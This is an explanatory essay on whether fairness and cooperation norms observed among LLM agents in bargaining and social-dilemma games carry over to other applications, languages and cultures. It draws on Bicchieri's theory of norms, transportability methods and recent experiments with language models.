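# Whether social norms observed in multi-agent AI systems carry over to other applications and cultures

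## Social norms in groups of AI agents, and the question of carrying over

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to think everyone in the group should. Queuing and returning favours are familiar examples. Researchers also look for social norms in groups of AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) to bargain, share resources or reach joint decisions. They have reported groups that split money evenly, agree on a principle of justice or punish members who do not contribute. It is much less clear whether such a norm will reappear when the agents do a different job or work among people of another culture.

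Suppose two agents play a bargaining game in English in which they divide 100 dollars, and in nearly every run they settle on 50 each. The developer concludes that the agents have a norm of equal division, and a hospital in another country proposes to let the same agents allocate its outpatient appointments. What can the hospital infer from the agents' behaviour in the game?

Agents that split money evenly in a game provide less evidence than it may seem about how they would allocate hospital appointments. In the game, the agents divide money between themselves, neither has a better claim, and the money can be split into any shares. At the hospital, they hand out appointments, which can't be split, to other people, some of them much sicker than others. "Equal" could mean first come, first served, a lottery, or the same waiting time for everyone, and a doctor might reject all of these and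 see the most urgent patients first. The prompts will also be in another language, and the patients and staff may have their own views about who should go first. Agents that split money evenly might still refuse to favour one patient over another who is just as sick, but that is a guess until somebody tests it, and designing the test requires some idea of what the agents were following in the game.

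### What makes a rule a social norm

The definition above goes back to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, starts from a behavioural rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. S has to be a situation with mixed motives, where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. R is then a social norm in P if enough members of P know that R exists and applies to S, and prefer to conform to it on condition that they hold two expectations:

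- an empirical expectation, that enough other members of P conform to R in situations of type S;
- a normative expectation, that enough other members of P expect them to conform as well.

For some people, the normative expectation is enough reason to comply because they find it legitimate. Others need to believe that the rest of the group may also reward or punish them. A norm doesn't require a fixed level of compliance. It can survive some violations, and people differ in how much compliance they need to see before they join in.

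Under this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and oblige them to return it. An observer who only counted returned favours would have missed the norm of reciprocity that led them to work at night.

The conditional preference distinguishes a social norm from regularities, conventions and moral principles, which can look the same from the outside. Wearing coats in winter is a mere regularity in Pittsburgh, because people would wear them whatever anyone expected. A convention, such as a form of greeting, does depend on expectations, but *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) argues that empirical expectations, about what others will do, are enough to sustain it. Someone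 who wants to coordinate with others has good reason to do as they do, and mostly harms herself if she doesn't. A moral principle is meant to be unconditional, so the fact that everybody else did it doesn't excuse murder, even though the fact that nobody else pays is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues.

The 50–50 agents could fit any of these descriptions. They might offer half regardless of what they have learned about their partners, or because matching the usual split is the easiest way to close a deal, or because the model treats equal division as right even when others cheat. All three would produce the same record of even splits. They would lead to different offers if circumstances changed, for instance if the agents learned that most others now keep 80 dollars for themselves.

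Two parts of the definition matter for the hospital, S and P. Bicchieri ties every norm to a class of situations (S). For example, the rules for allocating donor organs fairly differ from the rules for allocating PhD places, and a duty to return gifts may not apply if the gift was a bribe. She also ties every norm to a population (P), so the same rule can be a norm in one population and not in another. Moving from bargaining to appointments changes S, and moving to another country changes P. The definition doesn't guarantee that a norm will still hold after either change.

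*The Rules We Live By* also describes how people carry norms into a new situation. They compare it with ones they remember and follow the norm for whatever category seems to fit. Bicchieri notes that people learn to share equally, but also to reward merit and allow for need. A pile of money between two strangers brings equal sharing to mind, while a waiting room full of patients may well bring need to mind. The cues also vary between countries. Posters on Italian beaches used to ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, while Swedish appeals spoke of "our" environment.

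According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry, a norm's useful function does not by itself explain why the norm arose, and many norms persist although they are inefficient and widely disliked. This is a reason to doubt that a norm of equal division will appear everywhere just because it prevents quarrels and quarrels are harmful everywhere.

Bicchieri's definition of a social norm relies on beliefs and preferences, and language models may have neither. However, she offers the definition as a rational reconstruction, meaning a precise model that yields testable predictions, and she allows beliefs and preferences to be dispositions to act in certain ways, which need not be conscious. On that reading, an agent "expects" even splits if its behaviour changes in the appropriate way when the evidence about others changes, and an experimenter can leave open whether it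 has an inner life. Bicchieri was writing about people, though, so applying her definition to machines extends her account.

The definition is disputed even for humans. Lawless argues in *Social Norms and Social Practices* that theories that explain norms by individuals' attitudes get the order of explanation wrong. Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, start instead with the psychological mechanisms through which humans acquire and pass on norms. Norms may depend on those mechanisms, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything that corresponds to them. Bicchieri's account still has a practical advantage for testing AI agents, because an experimenter can change what an agent learns about others' behaviour separately from what it learns about their opinions.

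### Agents, personas and multi-agent systems

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses that feedback to adjust what it does next. It describes an LLM agent as a language model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, reads the model's answers, calls outside tools, keeps track of the state of the task and runs the loop. In the bargaining game, the harness would send the model the rules and the partner's latest offer, pick the number out of the model's reply and pass it on.

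A persona is the description in the prompt that tells the model whom to act as, such as "a university student". Giving an agent the persona of a nurse in Nairobi adds text to the prompt but doesn't change the model. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, a framework for repeating human experiments with AI agents, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) warn against treating such a persona as equivalent to a human subject, who has a body and a life history.

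In a multi-agent system, the result for each agent depends on what the others do. It needs rules about who speaks when, who sees which messages and how the group decides. The designer has to write down many rules that human groups leave unspoken. Deck and colleagues therefore sort the design of an agent study into four layers: the underlying model, the agent with its persona and memory, the interaction between agents, and the workflow that sets their tasks. The hospital's system could differ from the bargaining experiment at every layer, even if the developer calls it "the same agents".

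### Four games

Much of the evidence on fairness and cooperation comes from a few simple games. The amounts below are small and only illustrate the rules.

In the dictator game, one player receives 10 dollars and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about her own money keeps all 10. A fairness norm is a social norm about how to divide benefits, burdens or chances. Researchers often take a gift of 5 as a sign of such a norm, but kindness would produce the same gift.

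In the ultimatum game, the proposer suggests how to divide the 10 dollars. Both players get their shares if the responder accepts and nothing if he refuses. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1 dollar because it is better than nothing, and a proposer who foresees this offers no more. A responder who refuses 2 dollars gives up that money to deprive the proposer of 8, which researchers commonly read as enforcement of a fairness norm. Generous offers are harder to interpret, because a purely selfish proposer will also offer 5 if she fears that a lower offer would be refused. Comparing her offers with her gifts in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, helps to tell the motives apart.

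In the public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. Suppose four players have 10 dollars each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each player ends up with 20. But each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it. If three players contribute everything and the fourth, a free-rider, contributes nothing, the pot grows from 30 to 60 and everyone receives 15. The free-rider also keeps her original 10, so she ends up with 25. High contributions suggest a norm of cooperation, and some versions of the game let players pay to reduce a free-rider's earnings, which shows whether anyone is willing to enforce the norm.

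In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *The Rules We Live By* uses these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. In the repeated version, the same players meet again and can respond to earlier moves. Against a partner who cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, a player who cooperates for ten rounds gets 30, while one who defects for ten rounds gets 4 + 9 × 1 = 13. Researchers take lasting cooperation in this game to show a norm of cooperation or reciprocity. Here too there is a rival explanation, because, as Bicchieri acknowledges,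 even a selfish player may cooperate for a while if the players are not certain that everyone is selfish.

This last game also shows how a group could have a norm that does not appear in its behavior. Bicchieri argues that someone who follows a norm of cooperation no longer ranks the outcomes by money. She likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then defecting against a cooperator, and likes cooperating with a defector least. The game then has two Nash equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, in which neither player gains by changing only her own choice. If the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to her in that order, values chosen purely for illustration, and the other player cooperates with probability *p*, then cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*. She therefore cooperates if *p* is above one half and defects if it is below.

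So a player who puts the chance of cooperation at 60 per cent in one group and 40 per cent in another will cooperate in the first and defect in the second, even though the norm and the player's preferences are the same in both. Similarly, people in repeated dilemmas tend to start out cooperating and stop quickly once some of them defect.

### Why the question is open

Deck and colleagues name "the generalization of observed norms across applications and cultures" among the key open questions of their field, where an application is the kind of task the agents do. They point out that most research on LLMs relies on models whose training data come predominantly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and gives these models personas that reflect Western norms. When agents split goods evenly, the result may therefore owe much to the habits of the people who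 wrote the training text. *The Rules We Live By* notes that in traditional, authoritarian societies, people may allocate goods by rank, and everyone involved accepts the result as just. Nobody can say in advance whether agents with a different linguistic and cultural background would converge on the same norms as the agents in today's experiments.

Most experiments use a single task. Deck and colleagues, for example, had groups of agents choose a principle for distributing income. They concede that this covers only a fraction of what social norms involve, and that it is unclear how well behaviour in an experiment predicts behaviour in applied work. There is some reason to expect a connection. If agents link certain traits with gender in an experiment, the same link might affect how they judge job applicants, and early research on the inner workings of LLMs suggests that the models organise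 information into fairly stable concepts. Deck and colleagues treat that evidence as preliminary. Their caution seems right, because an agent with a stable concept of fairness could still allocate medical appointments either in equal shares or to the sickest first.

Models also change much faster than people. Deck and colleagues call findings about AI agents time-bound snapshots, because developers keep updating, retraining and replacing the models. If the hospital's supplier replaces the model next year, the even splits in the bargaining game will be evidence about agents the hospital no longer uses.

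## Stating exactly what is claimed to carry over

The statement "the agents are fair" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which agents, what they divide, or among whom. A developer could therefore defend it whether the hospital's agents drew lots or saw the sickest patients first.

A testable version names two settings. The source setting is the application, language, models and people for which someone has observed the norm. The target setting is the application, language, models and people for which someone claims that it holds. If the hospital works in Spanish, the two might look like this:

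| | Source setting | Target setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Application** | Two agents divide 100 dollars between themselves | Agents allocate outpatient appointments among patients |
| **Language** | English | Spanish |
| **Models** | The version the developer tested, with the date | The version the hospital will run, with the date |
| **People** | None, since the agents only play each other | The hospital's patients and staff |

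Dates belong in the claim because the supplier may replace the model. In *Knowledge Decays*, which is about politics in the age of the internet, Munger (2019) argues that "knowledge decay" can become a large source of error when the things social scientists study change quickly.

The claim also has to state what stays the same. Hospital appointments can't be split evenly, so the tester has to choose a counterpart to the even split before seeing any results. One possible counterpart is that two equally urgent patients who ask on the same day wait equally long on average. Another is that each patient gets the same number of appointments, which could lead to a different verdict about the same agents.

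### Level, ordering and response

A level claim is that the agents follow the norm about as often in the target setting as in the source setting. This claim needs a numerical equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that would still count as the same. An ordering claim is that the agents choose the same option most often in both settings. A response claim is that behaviour varies with circumstances, such as stakes or need, in the same way in both settings.

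An ordering claim can hold even when a level claim fails. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, groups of agents had to agree on one of four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average with a cap on inequality. The average with a guaranteed minimum was the most popular principle in all three persona languages, but its share varied. Of 34 groups in each language, 30 chose it in English (88%), 27 in Mandarin (79%) and 17 in Spanish (50%). With so few groups, the gap between English and Mandarin could easily be due to chance, but the gap between English and Spanish is much harder to explain that way. Applying the English level to Spanish would overstate the principle's popularity by 38 percentage points.

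Even the ordering claim is less certain than it looks. Among the Spanish-language groups, 17 chose the leading principle, two chose the cap on inequality, and 15 failed to agree. The lead is 17 to 2 if only agreements count, but 17 to 15 if "no agreement" counts as an outcome. Anyone who makes an ordering claim should list the options in advance and decide whether deadlock is one of them.

Response claims can fail too, as a study of people shows. Social discounting is the tendency to sacrifice more for people who are socially close, and researchers had found it repeatedly in different countries and laboratories. *Generalizability is not optional* reports a test with a protocol adapted to places in Bangladesh and Indonesia where literacy was low and resources were scarce. Social distance had no independent effect on generosity there, although it still did among participants in the United States.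 Several checks suggested that the method alone could not explain the difference.

A response claim should also specify whether it covers the size of the change or only its direction. In the experiments in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups allocated points over repeated rounds. The effect of past interaction grew as the number of rounds rose from 0 to 20, then levelled off at a size that depended on the model. A claim about the direction of the change would carry over between these models, but a claim about its size might not. Political scientists call agreement in direction sign-congruence, and Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, develop a formal framework for accumulating evidence.

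Level claims make most sense when the agents do the same job in both settings. Asking whether agents equalise waiting times "about as often" as they split 100 dollars evenly is odd, because the two rates measure different behaviour. For the hospital, a response claim is probably more useful, for example that the agents depart from equal treatment in both the game and the clinic when one party has a much greater need. The developer's game can't support that claim yet, because neither agent was needier than the other.

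### Four meanings of "another population"

When the target setting is in another country, people tend to say that the norm must hold "in another population". With AI agents the phrase can mean four things:

- **Other models.** The hospital may run a different model from the one the developer tested. When Deck and colleagues used US models, 21 of 33 groups chose the average with a guaranteed minimum and four chose the highest possible minimum. With Chinese models the figures were 15 and 14, close to a tie.
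- **Other personas or languages.** The model stays the same and the text in the prompt changes, as in the comparison of English, Mandarin and Spanish.
- **Other human users.** The model and the prompt stay the same, but different people deal with the agents. Patients in one place might accept the first appointment they get, while patients elsewhere plead or haggle, and the agents might treat them differently as a result.
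- **Other people whose norms serve as the standard.** Here the agents' behaviour need not change at all. The verdict changes because the tester compares them with somebody else.

It is easy to overlook that a comparison between AI agents and people can depend on which people were sampled. Deck and colleagues compared their agents with an earlier experiment on university students from Poland, Canada and the United States. In that experiment, 23 of 34 groups chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum, as did 29 of 33 groups of agents. A sample from elsewhere could have made the same agents look more or less like people.

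Two of the meanings, one about the language of the prompt and the other about the people who set the standard, are also easy to confuse. Deck and colleagues discuss an evaluation by the AI company Anthropic that used 2,556 survey questions on ethics and current events to test whether a model's answers matched the spread of opinion in a given country when the prompt asked for it. On their reading, this implies that a model prompted in Russian ought to take a distinctively Russian moral view. But patients in Spanish-speaking hospitals in Madrid, Lima and parts of Los Angeles may disagree about who should go first, so the language of the prompt doesn't always determine whose standard applies. Deck and colleagues also point out that agents shouldn't necessarily act on a view just because most people in a country hold it.

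A move abroad can change the model, the prompt, the users and the standard all at once. If the hospital then finds that its agents behave differently, or that its patients object, it won't know which change is responsible.

### External validity and transportability

Social scientists use the term external validity for the extent to which a finding holds outside the study that produced it. A common scheme, which goes back to the methodologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley in 1963, has four dimensions: populations, treatments, outcomes and settings. All four change for the hospital. The agents and people are different (population), and they learn about others' behaviour from appointment records rather than from a sentence in a prompt (treatment). The tester measures waiting times instead of shares of money (outcome), and the test takes place in a clinic in another country (setting).

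A study can be externally valid only for a particular target. Its relevance to that target also depends heavily on which features varied in the original study. If the developer ran the game with both small and large sums, the data cover both, and the remaining question is how common each will be in the target. But if the developer used only English, running more games in English would provide no data on Spanish.

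In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that the literature on the subject consists mostly of "threats", or lists of what might go wrong. They argue that citing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating the assumptions under which a result *would* carry over invites criticism. They set out to state those assumptions formally. They define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from an experiment to a new population that researchers can only observe. *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* makes a similar case for research across cultures and offers graphical criteria for deciding which inferences the data allow.

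Pearl and Bareinboim's main tool is the selection diagram. The researcher draws the causes as variables joined by arrows, and adds a marker, S, pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the population studied and the target population. Where she leaves S out, she is assuming that the mechanism is the same. If she has to point an S at every variable, she can't rely on any shared mechanism, and the experiment provides no information about the target population.

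### The reweighting formula

Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment *x* on an outcome *y* in each age group *z*. Researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, they can take the results for each age group from Los Angeles and weight them by New York's age distribution:

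P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for those in New York, and do(x) means that the experimenters assigned the treatment instead of letting people choose it. For a norm among agents, the same idea gives:

**target rate = sum over z of (rate given z in the source) × (share of z in the target)**

Here is an invented example. A developer has agents divide shared costs between the departments of a company. They split the costs evenly in 90 per cent of low-stake cases and 60 per cent of high-stake cases. Half of the developer's cases had low stakes, so the overall rate was 75 per cent. Two other companies now want to use the agents. At the first, 80 per cent of cases have low stakes, and at the second only 30 per cent do:

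- First company: (90% × 0.8) + (60% × 0.2) = 84%
- Second company: (90% × 0.3) + (60% × 0.7) = 69%

With a margin of five points, a simple level claim fails at both companies only because the mix of cases has changed. The agents treat each kind of case exactly as before. The ordering claim holds at both companies, since most splits are even at both levels of stakes.

All of this assumes that the rate given z is the same in both settings. Once the tester knows the stakes, knowing which company a case comes from must not help her predict how the agents will split the costs. In a selection diagram, this means no S node has an arrow pointing to the agents' choice. The formula can't be used to check this assumption, because it takes the rates from the source and only the shares from the target.

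### Why culture is likely to break the assumption

In the new setting, z may stand for something else. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this by replacing age with language skill, which is correlated with age but doesn't itself affect the outcome. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, a New Yorker will tend to be younger than an Angeleno with the same skill, and may well respond differently to the treatment. The reweighted figure would then be wrong even if the two cities had identical age distributions. "Low stakes" could mislead in the same way, because a 200-dollar bill may be trivial for one family and a month's income for another. If the agents respond to what the money means to the people involved, the tester should measure stakes relative to income.

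Better measurement won't help if the rule itself differs. In the study of social discounting, z would be social distance. Someone who reweighted US participants' generosity at each distance by how many close and distant partners people have in Bangladesh would predict that generosity falls with distance there, but it did not. The language comparison by Deck and colleagues points to the same problem in agents. The groups faced the same task in every language, so there was no difference in task mix to correct for, and the rate still fell from 88 to 50 per cent.

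Suppose a third company, in another country, also has low stakes in 80 per cent of its cases, but its agents split costs evenly in only 65 per cent of those and in 35 per cent of the high-stakes ones. Its overall rate is 59 per cent, 16 points below the developer's 75. The different mix of cases alone would have raised the overall rate by 9 points, to 84, but the different rates within each type of case lowered it by 25. Reweighting would therefore have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. A response claim would still have held, because the rate again drops by 30 points when the stakes are high.

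*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examined 680 studies from two large projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments on people. It treated one site as the source and another as the target, and adjusted for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The resulting 95 per cent prediction intervals contained the target's actual result less than 95 per cent of the time. Sometimes they did worse than intervals that ignored the differences between sites, because the adjustment understated the remaining uncertainty.

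Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standard scale, the part of the shift that the traits left unexplained was usually smaller than the visible difference in the traits. A tester could therefore use the visible difference as a rough guide to how wide the forecast should be. But they limit this finding to studies like theirs, in which everyone tries to follow the same protocol and differences arise by accident. The hospital is changing the task and the language on purpose, so it can't use this guide. It would have to run some cases in Spanish at each level of urgency and see what its own agents do.

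## Checking that the observed behaviour is a norm

Before the hospital pays for trial cases in Spanish, it should check whether the developer's agents were following a norm. Each possible reason for the even splits leads to a different forecast. If the agents split evenly because they expect others to do so and to approve of it, they will probably continue wherever those expectations hold. If they offer half because they fear a refusal, they will probably be less generous when nobody can refuse, as in the hospital, where patients have no offer to turn down. If 50 is just the number that tends to follow "divide 100 dollars" in their training text, we can't predict how they will behave in a task without dollars.

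### Generous offers and the fear of rejection

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) ran the ultimatum game with six language models, including GPT-5 mini, a small Mistral model and two sizes of Llama. The sum to divide was 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars. In some prompts the model played for itself and in others it advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. Each model answered about 50 times in every combination of these conditions, each time with a blank context.

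The average offer ranged from 7.5 per cent of the sum for GPT-5 mini to 68 per cent for the smaller Llama, while people typically offer 40 to 50 per cent. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Offers depended even more on whom the model played against and whom it played for. By the regression estimates, the larger Llama offered about 92 per cent of 10 dollars when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20 per cent when it advised a person. As a responder, the same model would accept 10 per cent on average.

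A norm of equal division can't explain offers far above half. Many of the models' written explanations describe refusal as the main danger and recommend giving more away to prevent it. Mistral, for example, advised a person to offer 9 out of 10 dollars. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that these seemingly altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". They are more careful in their January version, where they warn that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show how it arrived at an offer.

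Some arithmetic supports the caution. A proposer who wants money should multiply what she keeps by the chance that the responder accepts. Out of 10 dollars, an even split leaves her 5, an offer of 6 leaves her 4, and an offer of 9 leaves her 1. Even if the responder is certain to accept the larger offer, offering 6 is better for her only if he would refuse an even split more than 20 per cent of the time. For an offer of 9, the figure is 80 per cent. Neither is a sensible expectation. So if fear of rejection does explain these offers, the models were giving up too much money to avoid an unlikely refusal. An agent with that habit might overpay when it buys something for a user.

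The dictator game tests whether fear of rejection drives the generosity, because the recipient can't refuse. If it does, giving should fall sharply. If the agent instead follows a norm of equal division, it should give about half in both games. A partial fall would suggest a mixture, and a fairness norm could account for at most the generosity that remains, since kindness may explain some of it.

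The comparison only works if the two prompts are otherwise alike. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close. Its dictator and ultimatum prompts both ask for a single whole number out of 100 dollars, and the ultimatum prompt adds that both players get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. But the player's title also changes from "decision maker" to "proposer", and a strict test would keep it the same.

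Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared the two games directly in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They gave ten models the instructions from an earlier experiment with people in Northeast India and changed the wording as little as possible for the dictator game. The main change was calling the second player a "receiver" instead of a "responder". Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing as a dictator, so a fairness norm explains little of why it offered more in the ultimatum game.

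The other five models gave *more* when the recipient had no say. Polachek and colleagues take this as a failure to distinguish between the games. The result rules out the risk of rejection as the main reason for those five models' offers, but it doesn't fit a fixed rule of equal sharing either. The Llama and Mistral models that had made the most generous offers weren't tested, so it is still a hypothesis that the risk of rejection explains their offers.

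### Three ways to measure a norm

A tester can record what agents do, ask them what is appropriate, or ask them what they expect of others. Behaviour is the easiest to record and usually matters most to the people affected. But it doesn't show why agents act as they do, and it can hide a norm altogether, as it did among the Ik, who avoided accepting favours so that they wouldn't have to return them.

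Asking people what is appropriate has a different weakness, because they may give the answer that makes them look good. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) addresses this by paying participants to match each other's answers. They read about a situation, rate each possible action from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and earn money if their rating matches the one that most other participants gave. A participant who privately approves of keeping all the money, but thinks that most people don't, has the best chance of earning the reward by reporting the majority's view. Economists call such a method incentive-compatible, because it pays participants best to report honestly what the researcher wants to know. The ratings, combined with the assumption that people also care about money, predicted how giving changed across several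 versions of the dictator game.

The method works much less well with LLM agents. A model can't spend the money, so the payment is only another sentence in the prompt. If the tester rewards a model for matching copies of itself, the copies may agree because they share the same training, even if they have no norm. If the model has to match people's ratings, the task tests its knowledge of human norms, and its training data may include the published results. The tester also has to specify who is acting, since people sometimes judge an offer from a machine differently from the same offer from a person.

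Even a correct judgement may not predict what the agent does. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) told three models what percentage of a community thought it good to cooperate. The models then had to choose an action and publicly state how others should act. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they endorsed cooperation more often as the community's support grew, but they almost never cooperated. When the prompt described a wish to conform and did not ask for a public statement, cooperation became substantial once support passed 50 per cent. One interpretation is that the public statement had let the models conform without cooperating.

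Agents' written reasons can also fail to match their choices. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models personalities ranging from fair-minded to ruthless. As responders in the ultimatum game, the models changed how they talked about fairness, but they accepted an 80–20 split about 80 per cent of the time whatever their personality. A tester who had read only the written reasons would have reported a change in the agents' norms.

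Measuring what agents expect of others comes closest to testing for a norm as Bicchieri defines it. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. After each round, they privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. The answers grew more alike over time, though agents agreed more about what was typical than about what was acceptable. When an agent's contribution differed from its own answers, the agent tended to contribute closer to them in the next round.

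However, asking the questions changed the behaviour. Agents with an endowment of 10 contributed between 0.6 and 1.4 more, depending on the model, when the experimenters asked about expectations. The agents saw their earlier answers in later prompts, so the questions served as reminders. A tester can avoid this by asking in separate runs or by keeping the answers out of later prompts. Muralidharan and colleagues also asked each agent what it considered acceptable, whereas Bicchieri's normative expectation is an agent's belief about what the others think it should do.

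An agent may also report an expectation without acting on it. To check whether it acts on the expectation, the tester has to change what the agent learns about others and see which way its behaviour changes. Klingborg and colleagues did this in the snowdrift game, where one player's effort is enough to benefit both. A player earned $2.25 if both cooperated, $1.50 if only she did, $3 if only the other did, and nothing if neither did. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, she earns on average 1.5 + 0.75*p* dollars by cooperating and 3*p* by defecting, so cooperating earns her more when *p* is below two thirds.

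When the prompt reported the community's opinion without explaining why it mattered, cooperation generally fell as approval of cooperation rose. In the simplest version of the prompt, which didn't require a public statement, cooperation collapsed at about 67 per cent approval. The models seem to have treated approval as a sign that the partner would do the work, and so left the work to her. Someone following a norm of cooperation would have cooperated more as approval rose.

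The models did move the other way when the prompt said that the user cared about conforming and being consistent, but then the wish to conform came from the prompt. If the developer's agents split evenly because of such a sentence, the hospital would have no reason to expect the same behaviour unless it copied the sentence into its own prompt.

### Tests that should change nothing

A norm of sharing concerns who gets what, so the order of the options, the name of the currency and the choice of dollars over cents shouldn't affect how agents share. If they do, the result depends partly on arbitrary details of the prompt, which will differ in another application.

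Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested one such change on a large scale in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Two copies of the same model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma as suspects under interrogation. The numbers below are penalties, so lower is better, and the row player's penalty is listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
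| **Defect** | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

As in any prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in a single round by defecting, but two players who defect do worse than two who cooperate.

The experimenters then multiplied every penalty by the same positive number, λ. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, the average penalty is λ(10 − 8*p*) for cooperating and λ(6 − 6*p*) for defecting. The difference, λ(4 − 2*p*), is always positive, so defecting brings the smaller penalty, and for a given *p* it is smaller by the same proportion at every λ. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant changes neither a player's preferences nor the equilibria, so an agent that cares only about the penalties should behave identically at every scale.

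An agent with a norm might have a reason to react to larger penalties. Suppose it values following a norm of cooperation at a fixed amount *k*. It then cooperates in a single round when *k* is greater than λ(4 − 2*p*), so multiplying the penalties should make it cooperate less.

Han and colleagues tested five models at ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000, in five languages and with four pairings of a "cooperative" or "selfish" persona. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rate of cooperation over the ten scales, with ranges calculated before rounding.

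| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

Chance alone would produce some range between the highest and lowest of the ten rates. To check whether it could explain the observed range, the experimenters shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. For every model, at most about one shuffle in 400 produced a range as large as the observed one.

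The models also moved in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales, and GPT's cooperation rose too. If a norm with a fixed weight were driving their behaviour, cooperation would have fallen as the penalties grew. Averaging over the five models shrinks the range to 0.15, which is less than the individual ranges of three of them, so reporting only the average would make the agents look steadier than most of them are.

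### When a selfish persona cooperates more

The personas' effect on cooperation also depended on the scale of the penalties. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. The cooperative persona lowered Claude's cooperation by 22 percentage points at those scales and raised it by 21 points at the larger ones. It lowered Gemini's by 46 points at the smallest scales and raised it by 22 points at the larger ones. The personas had no effect on GPT at the larger scales, while Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at both the smaller and larger scales.

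Han and colleagues don't claim to know why. Some models may have mistaken the penalties for rewards, though this is only a guess. The table would then still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two options swapped. Mutual "defection" would give each player 6, mutual "cooperation" would give each 2, and a player who "cooperated" alone would get 10. A selfish agent would therefore choose the option that the experimenters counted as cooperation, and a cooperative agent would avoid it. The researchers' checks confirmed that the payoffs were recorded correctly, but not that the models understood the dilemma, and the Chinese and Arabic prompts told agents to maximise a reward. Misreading alone wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed only when the numbers were small. Still, because misreading is possible, it makes sense to ask agents how each choice would affect their own payoff before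 drawing conclusions about their norms.

The experimenters list other possible causes. The story and the persona stay the same when the penalties grow, so their weight relative to the penalties may change. Models may process fractions differently from whole numbers. Each company's training may also affect the result, and the models may have learned a distorted version of human reactions to stakes from text. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also covers only one game and one family of prompts, so it doesn't show that every model or norm is sensitive to scale.

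Klingborg and colleagues found some evidence against a general effect. When they multiplied their payoffs by 1,000, cooperation showed no clear, systematic change. But they only made payoffs larger, starting from a top payoff of 3 dollars, while the largest shifts in the other experiment came at the low end of the range, so both results could be right. A tester should therefore include numbers of the size that the target application will use. If one clinic records urgency from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, that difference alone is enough reason to run a test.

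### Wording in dictator games

Smaller changes can matter too. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game with ten neutral rewordings of the instructions. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instruction a developer places before the user's request). Most models usually split evenly, whereas people give away about 28 per cent on average.

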